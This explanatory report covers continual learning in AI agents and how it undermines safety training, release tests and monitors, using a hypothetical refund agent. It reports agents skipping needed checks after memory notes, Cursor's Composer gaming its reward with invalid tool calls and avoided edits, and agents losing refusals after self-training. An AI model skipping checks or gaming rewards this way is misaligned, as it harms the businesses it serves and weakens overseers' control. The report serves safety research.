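# Safety preparations for AI agents that keep learning: which depend on weight updates, which on external memory, and which on neither

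## What is continual learning, and which safety work assumes it is absent?

Continual learning is lasting change in an AI agent's behaviour that comes from what the agent encounters during deployment, when people use it for real work. An agent is a program built around a large language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. For example, it might look up records, send messages or move money. Today's agents learn from their work only in limited ways, and many developers are trying to change that. This matters for safety because developers designed most safety methods for a model that does not change after deployment.

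### From training to release

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on the input text and on billions of stored numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the output becomes useful. A snapshot of the weights therefore captures what a model knows, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's introduction to the subject in Transformer.

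Most training happens in one long run over an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter round that starts from the resulting weights and uses a chosen set of examples. Safety training is fine-tuning aimed at how the model behaves. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training adjusts the weights to make answers like the ones they preferred more likely. A model that declines to write malware does so largely because safety training changed its weights.

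Information can also reach a model through its context window, which holds the text it processes before it answers, such as the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results. New text in the context can greatly change the answer without changing any weights. The context normally disappears when the session ends. When a chatbot seems to remember someone from last week, it is usually because the software around the model saved notes and put them back into the context.

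Fazl Barez's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) gives the usual order of work as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The weights stay fixed after the freeze, so customers get the same model that testers examined. Improvements come in new versions, which go through their own tests.

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues write $z_{s,t}$ for the internal state of a system after turn $t$ of session $s$ (weights, memories, earlier messages) and treat its answer to an input $x$ as a draw from the distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. In a frozen system, $z_{s,t} = z_{0,0}$ for every $s$ and $t$, so the answer depends only on $x$ and chance. A test result from March therefore still holds in June, and a government institute's result also holds for a customer.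 Once the system learns, $z$ changes, and it can change differently for different users.

### A support agent that stops checking

In a hypothetical case, a shop runs a support agent that is allowed to grant refunds. Before release, the developer trains it to ask for the order number and look up the order, and it does so every time in testing. A month after release, it starts granting refunds without checking the number. It learned this from ordinary work. Customers grumbled about finding the number, quick refunds earned good ratings, and perhaps a staff member told it to skip the lookup for someone whose returned parcel had already arrived. Nobody attacked the system or edited its instructions, and each lesson was reasonable enough in the situation where it arose.

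Researchers have already produced similar failures. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) give the example of a service agent whose memory links refunds with positive feedback, so it offers refunds nobody asked for. To test the general pattern, they wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case put a record of past actions and the feedback on them into the model's context, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action that had scored well before, even though this harmed the user or the business. The researchers wrote the records by hand, which makes the result easier to interpret but less realistic. They report similar behaviour when they simulated whole interactions.

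*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), a later study, tests more directly whether notes lead agents to skip needed checks. Agents did small coding chores, such as deleting a stale to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote itself a note. The agent was then given simulated high-stakes tasks in a new session with the note loaded. Without notes, the two models studied most closely acted without a needed check in under 1% of episodes. With notes, the rate was between 66% and 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and between 35% and 58% for Claude Opus 4.7, depending on the set of tasks. In some tasks the agent could have run the check without asking anyone, just as the shop's agent could with its order numbers.

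These figures show that a harmless exchange is enough to lead an agent into error later. They do not estimate how often deployed agents go wrong, because the software loaded the note automatically every time and the researchers chose tasks where the note did not apply. Suppose the agent should act directly in one context, $c_0$, and check first everywhere else. A note that records (act, $c_0$) is safe if the agent follows it exactly. If the note omits the condition, it applies to every context, even though acting directly is correct only in $c_0$. Liang and colleagues also found that agents applied memories too broadly even when those memories had kept their original scope, so careful note-writing would not remove the problem.

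### What counts as continual learning

Whether the shop's agent has undergone continual learning is, oddly, a matter of dispute, because the answer depends on where the lesson ended up.

Researchers traditionally defined continual learning in terms of catastrophic forgetting, according to *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026). Training a network on task B tends to overwrite what it learned from task A, and continual learning meant acquiring B without losing A. That definition ties the term to weights, and Barez also uses it this way. Under the heading "This Is Not RAG or Memory", he distinguishes continual learning from methods such as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches stored documents into the context. The distinction matters in practice because somebody can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.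 Transformer likewise describes learning as, at its core, the updating of weights.

Others define continual learning more broadly. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels: in-context (CL1), where information builds up within one session; storage-based (CL2), where the system writes to an external store that outlasts the session; and parameter-based (CL3), where the system's parameters change after release. The research group Aether, in its 2026 post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, treats updates to text and updates to weights as forms of continual learning. It regards the dangers as much more severe when people cannot read the updates and when nothing limits how far the updates can move the agent from the version that was tested. Much everyday usage is also this broad. *Learning on the Job* (2026) has "continual learning" in its subtitle but changes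 no model weights, and *Continual Learning Bench*, a 2026 test suite, covers agents that rely on their context or on dedicated memory systems.

The wider sense of "continual learning", which covers both weight updates and external memory, is more useful here. The shopkeeper loses the same money whether the lesson is stored in weights or in a note, and the release-day test is equally out of date. More importantly, the definition should leave open which safety tools depend on where lessons are stored. Barez's contrast between deleting a document and altering a network is still important, as a difference between forms of continual learning. Liang and colleagues add a qualification: deleting a note helps only after somebody has identified it as the cause of the problem, and the notes in their experiments came from benign requests, with no malicious content for a filter to catch.

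The definition excludes a new model version from the developer and a single round of fine-tuning ordered by a customer. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude both because neither is continuous, autonomous adaptation to experience. The definition also excludes a library of documents that the agent reads but never adds to. Because learning must be "lasting", part of CL1 is excluded too. An ordinary chat whose contents vanish at the end of the session does not count, but a record that the agent carries in its context from one job to the next does.

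### The advantage of acting last

Safety work usually comes at or near the end of training, and no later training undoes it. Aether calls this the last-mover advantage and says continual learning takes it away. Its post credits the writer Samuel Knoche with the related worry that continual learning breaks the "frozen weights assumption".

Several kinds of safety work assume that continual learning is absent. Safety training depends on the weights staying as training left them, and release tests depend on the tested agent being the one in use. Some developers also filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it, but an agent that can read and retain that material during deployment bypasses the filter. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers calibrate post-release monitors on the released model, so a monitor that reads the model's written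 reasoning may raise false alarms about things the system has since learned to do properly, or miss new kinds of failure. The abstract of a 2025 keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, makes the broader criticism that many techniques for evaluation and alignment assume a single static base model.

The assumption that an agent stays the same after testing still mostly holds for weights. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues dated 2 October 2026, still describes the parameters of deployed language models as largely static. The assumption is weaker for behaviour, because memory features that persist across sessions are in wide use. An agent with frozen weights can therefore behave differently from how it did when it passed its tests.

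It is unclear which methods developers will use for continual learning. They might repeatedly retrain the shared weights on data from use (online fine-tuning), train a small set of extra weights for each customer (per-user adapters), let some weights change while the model reads (test-time training), keep searchable notes (retrieval memory), or hold the whole record of past work in a very long context. They may well combine several of these. The evidence so far does not show which works best. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods on one fairly small model, Qwen3-8B. Methods that only rewrote the prompt fitted each new stage quickly but then did badly on later ones. Online reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, adapted best when facts had changed but was sensitive to noisy rewards. The paper concludes that prompts alone fall short in most of the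 settings it tried. However, *Learning on the Job* reports that an agent using Mistral Large with frozen weights and an external memory reached 2.6 times the single-attempt success of a version with a static document store. That comparison does not show how well retraining would have worked.

Forecasts of when continual learning will arrive vary just as widely. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicting that it "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, but also cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expected it to remain a bottleneck for years. In January 2026, Barez thought continual learning as he defines it was still far off for frontier models. Yet companies already sell a version of it for open models. Inc. Russia reports that the startup Trajectory collects data on how well a customer's model performs at work and retrains the model automatically. Aether's companion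 post on *angles of attack for continual learning safety* lists the order and dates of the milestones among its open questions.

Waiting to see which design prevails would mean that the first agents built on it were deployed before anyone had adapted the safeguards. It would also give up some influence over the design. Pacchiardi and colleagues want developers to prefer learning mechanisms that evaluators can test, and that preference is most likely to influence the choice while it is still open.

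### Three questions for every tool

Preparing for an unknown design requires finding out what each safety tool needs from it. This mainly means asking what the tool must observe, what it compares those observations with, and what it must be able to change. If none of these depends on where lessons are stored, the tool is design-independent, and the same procedure gives the same protection under all five designs. If the tool's purpose stays the same but engineers must rebuild the procedure for each kind of storage, the tool needs a separate version for each design. If the tool protects only when lessons are stored in a particular way, it is design-specific.

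In the refund case, suppose the shop's payment software compares each refund request with the shop's order records and blocks any payment without a valid order number. This safeguard is design-independent because it works the same wherever the agent stores its lessons. It doesn't remove the lesson, though, and an agent that has learned to skip one check may have learned to skip others that no software enforces.

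The developer can rerun the release test on the current agent, compare its replies with those from release day, and restore an earlier saved copy if they have changed for the worse. The test questions can stay the same for every design, but each design needs its own tool for saving and restoring the agent's current state, because copying a folder of notes is a different job from copying weights that change while the agent reads.

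Searching the agent's notes for any sentence that waives the order number requirement is a design-specific safeguard. It compares the notes with the refund policy and deletes any entry that conflicts with it, so it can't find a lesson stored in the weights.

These grades measure how much a tool depends on the agent's design, not how well it works. Searching the notes, for example, could catch the lesson before the first bad refund, which the payment check can never do. Combined designs are harder to grade, because an agent that keeps notes and is also retrained on its own transcripts could still have the habit after losing the note.

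## Where do the five designs keep what an agent learns?

Apart from random sampling, a language model's answer depends only on its weights and the text in its context, so a lesson from deployment can affect an answer only by changing one or the other. The five designs differ in which of these they change, what form they store the lesson in between customers, and how long they keep it. Any of them could store the shop agent's lesson that refunds go more smoothly when it skips the order number.

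### Online fine-tuning

Training moves the weights in small steps. For each weight, a calculation finds how much the result would change if that weight rose slightly, and the full list of these slopes is the gradient. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $J(\theta)$ for the average reward the model earns, one step is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. Online fine-tuning repeats such steps on data from the model's own use.

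Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has described doing this in a commercial product. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept with probability $p$, showing the suggestion earns $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$ on average, so the model does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance. The gradient then comes from a standard result in reinforcement learning:

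$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s, \theta)\, R(s,a)\big].$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s,\theta)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward that followed.

In the shop, $s$ is a customer's message, $a$ is "grant the refund without a lookup" and $R$ is the customer's rating. A good rating makes $R$ positive, so the step makes the agent more likely to take the same action after similar messages. Because the agent uses the same weights for every customer, the change also affects customers who weren't in the original conversation. $R$ is a single number that doesn't record why the customer was pleased, so the formula treats a refund that was quick because the agent was efficient the same as one that was quick because the agent skipped a check.

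The formula holds only for actions that the current model produced. After each step the old data is slightly out of date, so Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect new data. In September 2025, one round of this took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach for Composer, the model behind Cursor's coding agent. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version and releases it if it passes. Cursor could do this as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live traffic, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often,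 and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

The loop also taught Composer two unwanted behaviors. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Later it began to edit less often, asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. Staff noticed and changed the reward both times. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to go unnoticed with real users than in simulated tasks, because people trying to get work done will complain. That is plausible for code, where the person giving feedback is usually the one harmed by a bad edit. It is less plausible for refunds, because a customer who gets one without a check has no reason to complain and the shop bears the loss.

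Cursor's loop is best described as near-online, because the weights stay fixed for a few hours between releases and each new version is tested first. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count a provider's new versions as continual learning, which strictly rules out every Composer checkpoint. But each checkpoint learns from ordinary use, and the cycle is too short for the usual months of preparation, so the loop is closer to continual learning than to a yearly model launch. It is also a partial exception to their description of weight changes after deployment as a subject of research. The March post reports results for Composer 1.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* covers the later Composer 2.5, which builds on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights Moonshot, its developer, has published. The five-hour cycle may not have carried over to Composer 2.5.

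### Per-user adapters

An adapter leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction. The usual form is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to avoid storing a full copy of a large model for every task. Much of a language model consists of large grids of weights called matrices. If $W_0$ is one of these, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted version is

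$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k},$$

where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is at first identical to the base. (Implementations also multiply $BA$ by a fixed scaling factor.)

A rank-$r$ adapter has $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ trainable values (*Bayesian-LoRA*, 2026), compared with $d_{\text{in}}d_{\text{out}}$ for the whole matrix. A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, the adapter adds $8 \times (4096 + 4096) = 65{,}536$, or about 0.4% as many. For GPT-3, whose weights fill 350 gigabytes, Hu and colleagues reduced the adapter to 35 megabytes. Storing a hundred customized models then took about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes.

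A provider can therefore keep a separate adapter for each shop. The refund lesson would be stored in one shop's $A$ and $B$, and other shops on the same base model would never see it. To undo the lesson, the provider subtracts $BA$ and recovers $W_0$ exactly. Providers often merge $BA$ into $W_0$ to produce answers faster, and they can then subtract it only if someone has kept $A$ and $B$. Subtraction also restores the released model only if the base weights have not otherwise changed. If the provider also fine-tunes those shared weights, the adapter is applied to a model it was not trained on.

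A small adapter can still change behaviour substantially, because its rank limits how many independent directions a correction can use but not how large the correction can be. At rank 1, $BA$ becomes $ba^\top$, with $b$ a column of numbers and $a^\top$ a row, and the correction for an input $x$ is $b(a \cdot x)$. In a simplified example, $a \cdot x$ is large whenever a customer asks for a refund, and adding $b$ to the layer's output makes the model more likely to grant it. This one direction is enough to produce the bad habit, and doubling $b$ doubles the correction. In their GPT-3 experiments, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough even where the full rank was 12,288. They also note that adapter training approaches ordinary fine-tuning as the rank rises.

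*Bayesian-LoRA* points out that a standard adapter also lacks any measure of uncertainty. The numbers in $A$ and $B$ are a single best estimate, with no record of whether it came from three complaining customers or three thousand.

Adapters are common. *S-LoRA* (2023), which presents a way to serve thousands of them at once, reported that people had already made hundreds of thousands. Most are trained only once, though, and an adapter counts as continual learning only if a system keeps retraining it on the customer's own traffic. There is less commercial evidence of this kind of retraining. It is unclear whether Trajectory's automatic retraining uses adapters, and Cursor wrote in March that it was exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations.

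### Test-time training

In test-time training, gradient steps happen while the model reads. The clearest version comes from Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. The model predicts each token of its input before processing it, and the loss $\ell_t$ measures how far the prediction was from the token $x_t$ that actually came next:

$$\ell_t(W) = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x_{t-1}; W),\, x_t\big), \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1}).$$

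$\mathrm{CE}$ is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct token. After a long input, the changed weights, often called fast weights, hold a compressed record of what the model has read.

Under this rule, the weights learn whatever makes the text easier to predict, with no rating or reward involved. If the shop's agent works through a log of many refunds issued without an order number, each step makes another such refund a more likely continuation. The method also takes a step on the agent's own output once that output fills a batch, so an agent that skips a check would then be training on that omission.

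Tandon and colleagues update only the feed-forward layers (the parts that process each token separately) in the last quarter of the model, in batches of about 1,000 tokens. Each block in that quarter also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model knew before. Ordinary attention, which lets a model use earlier text, covers only the latest 8,000 tokens or so. Before release, a longer round of training sets the starting weights $W_0$ so that the updates will help.

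Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, use a richer rule on a separate memory network $\mathcal{M}$:

$$\mathcal{M}_t = (1-\alpha_t)\mathcal{M}_{t-1} + S_t, \qquad S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell(\mathcal{M}_{t-1}; x_t).$$

The network learns to map a "key" computed from each token to a "value", and $\ell$ is the squared error of that mapping. The gradient, called surprise, is large when the input differs from what the memory predicts. $S_t$ carries over some surprise from earlier tokens, and $\theta_t$, here a single number and not the model's weights, sets how much the newest surprise counts. The first refund without a lookup would change the memory more than the fiftieth. The term $\alpha_t$ makes the memory fade. If it stayed at 0.001, about 37% of an update would remain after 1,000 further steps, ignoring the carry-over in $S_t$. In practice it varies with the input,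 and a value near 1 wipes the memory. Another set of weights, meant for knowledge about the task, stays fixed throughout.

When the input ends, the system can restore the starting weights, which erases everything the fast weights learned. Tandon and colleagues treat a reset between documents as the normal case. Resets were slow on their hardware, so they left short documents out of training to avoid having several in one sequence. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) call test-time training a kind of in-context learning, because what it acquires "does not persist once the current context is removed". With a reset after each input, the refund lesson lasts for one chat if the input is a customer's chat, or for a month if the input is a month of work.

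The reset is a design choice, though, and developers have some reason to drop it. Tandon and colleagues cite a robotics study in which leaving it out led to much larger gains. *Nested Learning* also proposes a memory whose blocks update at different speeds. The fast blocks adapt and forget quickly, while the slow ones keep knowledge for longer. In such a model, there is no single answer to what is reset when the input ends, because the lesson might disappear from the fast blocks within a day but stay in the slow ones.

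Fast weights seem to be poor at holding exact details. Tandon and colleagues hid a string in a long passage and asked models with 3 billion weights to find it. At 128,000 tokens, a model with attention over the whole text found a random identifier, much like an order number, 64% of the time, while the test-time training model found it 3% of the time. On the easiest version of the task, the test-time training model's score fell from 46% to 24%, 13% and 6% as the passage grew from 16,000 tokens to 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000. Its attention window covered 50%, 25%, 12.5% and about 6% of those passages. The scores are close to these percentages, which suggests that the model found the string only when it was still inside the window, and that the fast weights added almost nothing. The same model predicted ordinary text better than full attention did over the whole length, so the updates preserved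 something useful. These experiments did not test whether the updates could also preserve a work habit, so that remains an open question.

This design is further from commercial use than the others. The models in *Titans* had at most 760 million weights. *Titans Revisited* (2025) tried to rebuild the system and found it hard to reproduce, because the original came without code and left several design choices unclear. Tandon and colleagues published their code, but they describe their experiments as small and medium-scale work meant to inform production.

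### Retrieval memory

An agent with retrieval memory stores what it learns outside the model, and its weights don't change after release. A stored lesson affects the agent in four steps.

1. The agent, or a separate program that reviews its transcripts, writes an entry $m_i$, such as "Customers dislike looking up the order number. Quick refunds get good ratings."
2. An indexing program turns the entry into a vector $e(m_i)$, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists.
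3. When a new message $q$ arrives, the program scores every entry, commonly by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,
$$\mathrm{sim}(q, m_i) = \frac{e(q)\cdot e(m_i)}{\lVert e(q)\rVert\,\lVert e(m_i)\rVert},$$
and selects the $k$ entries with the highest scores.
4. The software places those entries in the context, and the model answers from the message and the entries together.

An entry outside the top $k$ has no effect on that answer. Suppose $k$ is 5 and a customer writes "I want my money back". The refund note ranks second, so the agent skips the lookup. When the next customer writes "the kettle arrived cracked", five notes about kettles and deliveries outrank the refund note, so the agent correctly asks for the order number. The same agent with the same store looks careful or careless depending on the customer's wording. Adding an unrelated note can also push the refund note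 out of the top five, and deleting one can bring it back.

Many current agents use simpler selection rules. Coding agents often keep a file of standing notes that the software loads at the start of every session, as in the experiments by Liang and colleagues. A skill file holds instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with small programs attached, and the agent loads it when the task comes up. If the shop's agent can edit its own "handling refunds" skill, it might record what it learned by deleting a line, which leaves no offending sentence for anyone to find. A skill that only the developer edits does not count as continual learning.

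Retrieval memory is the most established of the designs for keeping lessons between sessions. Pacchiardi and colleagues list ChatGPT's memory across sessions, Anthropic's agent skills and agents that edit files among the examples. They note that such a store can serve one user or many. A private store keeps the refund lesson with one employee. If all the shop's agents share the store, the lesson spreads as widely as it would through a weight update, as soon as somebody saves the note.

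### Long context

The simplest design adds nothing to the model and keeps the record of past work in its input. It relies on attention. For each token in the context, the model computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. To process position $i$ it computes a query $q_i$ and takes a weighted average of the values so far:

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})},$$

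where $d$ is the length of the vectors. Each earlier token keeps its own key and value, so new text does not overwrite old text. The exact message in which a staff member waived the lookup, and the reason given for it, are still there a hundred conversations later. The 64% score above shows that a model may still fail to find a particular detail.

The drawback is that the model has to compare each new token with all the earlier ones, so the computation per token rises with the length of the record. Tandon and colleagues built their alternative to avoid this, and at 128,000 tokens it read its input 2.7 times as fast as full attention. The length of the record is also limited. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives Composer 2.5's maximum input as 200,000 tokens. If a refund conversation takes 2,000 tokens, a hundred would fit, perhaps a few days' work in a busy shop.

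Software must then remove some of the text. It can drop the oldest part, in which case the agent loses what it learned there and its behaviour may return to what it was at release. More often, for long jobs, software has a model write a summary and continues from that. Suppose the original record reads "Manager allowed a refund without lookup because the returned parcel had already arrived." A summary might shorten this to "manager allowed refunds without lookup". The agent's rule is now broader, although the agent has met no new customer and received no new feedback. Summarising can therefore be a learning event in itself, and anyone who wants to know when the agent picked up the habit would need the text from both before and after the summary.

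Long context windows are standard in commercial models, but they support continual learning only if the software carries the record from one job to the next.

### Combined designs and the three levels

An agent can use all of these at once. For customer $u$, its answer is then a draw from

$$p\big(\cdot \mid W_0 + \Delta W_t + B_uA_u,\; F,\; m_{(1)},\dots,m_{(k)},\; c\big),$$

where $\Delta W_t$ is the change from online fine-tuning up to time $t$, $B_uA_u$ is the customer's adapter, $F$ stands for the current fast weights, the $m$'s are the retrieved notes and $c$ is the rest of the context. Each design lets one of these terms vary. *Titans* already combines two of them, since it pairs a memory that learns during reading with attention over recent text.

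The three levels that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose fit the simple cases: long context is CL1 (in-context), notes are CL2 (storage-based), and online fine-tuning and adapters that keep learning are CL3 (parameter-based). The levels are harder to apply when a lesson lasts for a longer or shorter time than its storage location would suggest.

Fast weights are hard to classify. They are parameters that change after release, which suggests CL3, but they leave nothing behind after a reset, which suggests CL1. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite *Nested Learning* as an example of CL3, while *Nested Learning* classes test-time training as in-context learning. Both can be right, because the model that *Nested Learning* proposes also has slower blocks meant to keep what they learn. The sensible way to classify a system is by what it does at the end of a session. If the software discards the fast weights,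 they are CL1, and if it saves them and reloads them for the next session, they are CL3, even though the architecture is the same. Long context has a milder version of the problem, since a record that software saves to disk and loads into the next session works much like a store.

Some stores hold activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Cartridges, a method Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2025, compresses a set of documents into a fixed number of key and value vectors. Training adjusts those vectors until the model answers much as it would with the full documents in its context. The software then loads the vectors in place of the text. Under the definitions, this is CL2 because the weights stay fixed and the store sits outside the model. But a refund lesson stored this way is as hard to read as one in an adapter, so not every CL2 store consists of notes a person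 can check.

The reverse also happens when an agent rewrites the program around its model. Pacchiardi and colleagues count such changes to an agent's architecture as CL3, and the result is ordinary code that a programmer can read. They also count updating a retrieval index as partly CL3. That makes sense in the kettle example, where a change to the index can affect whether the refund note is selected, even if the note itself hasn't changed.

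Lessons can also move from one level to another. Suppose the agent works for a month with the refund note $m$ in its context, and the developer then fine-tunes the model on that month's transcripts. The transcripts show refunds without lookups, so the new weights produce refunds without lookups, whether or not the note is present. A developer can do this deliberately to save space in the context, by training new weights $\theta'$ so that

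$$p(\cdot \mid \theta', x) \approx p(\cdot \mid \theta, m, x)$$

for a wide range of requests $x$. The lesson began as CL2 and is now CL3 as well. For a while there are two copies, one of them readable, and a log that covers only the note store would show nothing unusual on the day the second copy appeared. This is probably the most important hybrid to plan for, since agents with memory produce exactly the transcripts that a developer would want to train on.

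### Four properties that matter for safety tools

The levels leave out several facts that a safety tool needs, and four properties cover most of them. A lesson is readable if a person can tell what it is by looking at the stored item. It is separable if someone can remove it and recover the released model. It is bounded if the design itself limits how far the lesson can change the agent's behaviour. The fourth property is whether the lesson is shared by all users or confined to one user or customer.

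The designs differ in how finely a developer can separate out what the agent has learned. With online fine-tuning, a developer who has kept the release weights can always compute $\Delta W_t = W_t - W_0$, but that difference mixes the refund habit with every useful thing the model learned in the same weeks, and restoring the old weights removes all of it. With a note store, the developer can remove entries one at a time.

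The five designs limit how much material can affect an answer, through the rank of an adapter, the number of layers that change, the number of notes selected or the length of the window. Liang and colleagues' experiments with short notes showed that limiting material only weakly limits behaviour, so none of the designs is strongly bounded. The table describes each design without extra safeguards.

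| Design | Readable | Separable from the base model | Bounded in how far it can change behaviour | Shared or per-user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online fine-tuning | No | Only all at once, by restoring the release weights | No; all the weights can move | Shared |
| Per-user adapter | No | Yes, if the provider keeps the adapter and the base stays fixed | Weakly; rank limits the directions of change but not their size | Per user or customer |
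| Test-time training | No | Yes, by resetting the fast weights to their starting values | Weakly; only some layers change, and a reset ends the effect | Usually per session; longer or wider if the system saves the fast weights |
| Retrieval memory | Yes for text, no for activations | Yes, entry by entry, unless training has copied the lesson into the weights | Weakly; only the selected entries act, but a short one can change a great deal | Either, depending on who can use the store |
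| Long context | Yes, though the record may be very long | Yes, by clearing or editing the record | Weakly; the window limits the amount of text but not its effect | Usually per user or per job |

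## Does safety training survive later learning?

After an agent's release, changes to its weights or new text in its context can make its safety training less effective, and researchers have measured both effects. How much less effective depends a good deal on what the agent learns, and some learning barely affects refusals.

Most studies count refusals of harmful requests because those are easy to score. Only a few experiments measure whether an agent keeps taking routine precautions, such as looking up an order before it pays, which the shop's agent stops doing.

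### Further training on harmless data

It isn't obvious why training on refund conversations should affect how a model answers a request for malware. Let $L_{\text{new}}$ be the loss on the new data. One small training step changes the log-probability of refusing a harmful request $x$ by roughly

$$\Delta \log p_\theta(\text{refuse}\mid x) \approx -\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{new}}(\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{refuse}\mid x).$$

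The refund data contains no requests for malware, so $L_{\text{new}}$ doesn't reward refusing them. But both gradients are taken with respect to the same weights, and their dot product is rarely exactly zero. If training the agent to be more obliging with customers also makes it more obliging in general, it will refuse less often.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to this problem. Later work suggests that the effect depends on the kind of harmless data the model learns from. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026), five small Qwen and Llama models (0.5 to 8 billion weights) learn from the questions people put to them. The model answers each question 64 times, the most common answer is treated as correct, and each attempt that matches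 it earns a reward of 1. The weight changes build up over 250 steps, so despite its name, the method is closer to online fine-tuning than to a design that resets after each input.

When all the questions were competition mathematics, safety barely changed. The researchers tried three sets of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get round refusals) on each of the five models. In 14 of the 15 combinations, the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer changed by six percentage points or less, and in the fifteenth it fell by 30 points. But when they added 50 harmless instruction-following prompts to the mathematics, that share rose in all three models for which they report results. They think this happened because rewarding a model for following instructions makes it comply more with every kind of request. A support agent's work is much more like following instructions than competition mathematics,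 so the second result is probably a better guide to what would happen at the shop.

In the same experiments, mixing jailbreak prompts into the questions made most models safer, with the share of harmful answers falling in 13 of 15 combinations. This happened because of the vote. If a model refuses in most of its 64 attempts, refusing counts as correct and earns the reward. Refusals also tend to end in the same few words, which helps them win the vote. The only clear increase in harmful answers was from 82% to 94% on one prompt set, for a single model. The extra caution came with weaker mathematics, as Llama-3B scored 31.5% after ordinary training but only 18% to 22% after training on the mixture.

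Learning by majority vote therefore reinforces whatever the model already does most of the time. A shop's agent that still looked up most orders would drift back towards looking them all up. Customer ratings don't have this effect, because they reward a skipped lookup even if the agent has skipped only one.

Shao and colleagues studied systems that train on tasks they set for themselves, and safety scores fell in all of them. Several of these systems started from Qwen2.5 base models, which had not had the usual safety training, so their decline shows little about whether that training lasts. SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer, provides better evidence. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before self-training, but carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites afterwards. Safety declined gradually in a separate run that the researchers scored every ten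 steps. They also report that safety fell even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also change how it behaves elsewhere. Betley, Tan and colleagues named this emergent misalignment in 2025, after they fine-tuned models on insecure code and found misaligned behaviour in areas unrelated to code.

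In the refund case, for example, the agent could learn the rule "skip the order lookup" or the rule "skip any check that customers dislike". Both rules lead to the same actions and earn the same ratings in refund conversations, so the data doesn't favor the narrower one. The shop would find out which rule the agent had learned only when a customer objected to some other check, such as proof of identity before a change of address.

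It is uncertain how far this carries over to learning during deployment. Shao and colleagues point out that Betley's team trained on examples chosen for being insecure, whereas a deployed agent's bad lessons are mixed with a lot of ordinary good work. That mixture might weaken the effect. But Aether's post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that emergent misalignment has many unexpected triggers. A developer can remove such triggers from the data it chooses for training before release, but by default nobody selects deployment data with safety in mind. Nobody seems to have tested whether a lesson as mild as the refund habit leads to broader misalignment.

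### Test-time training and adapters

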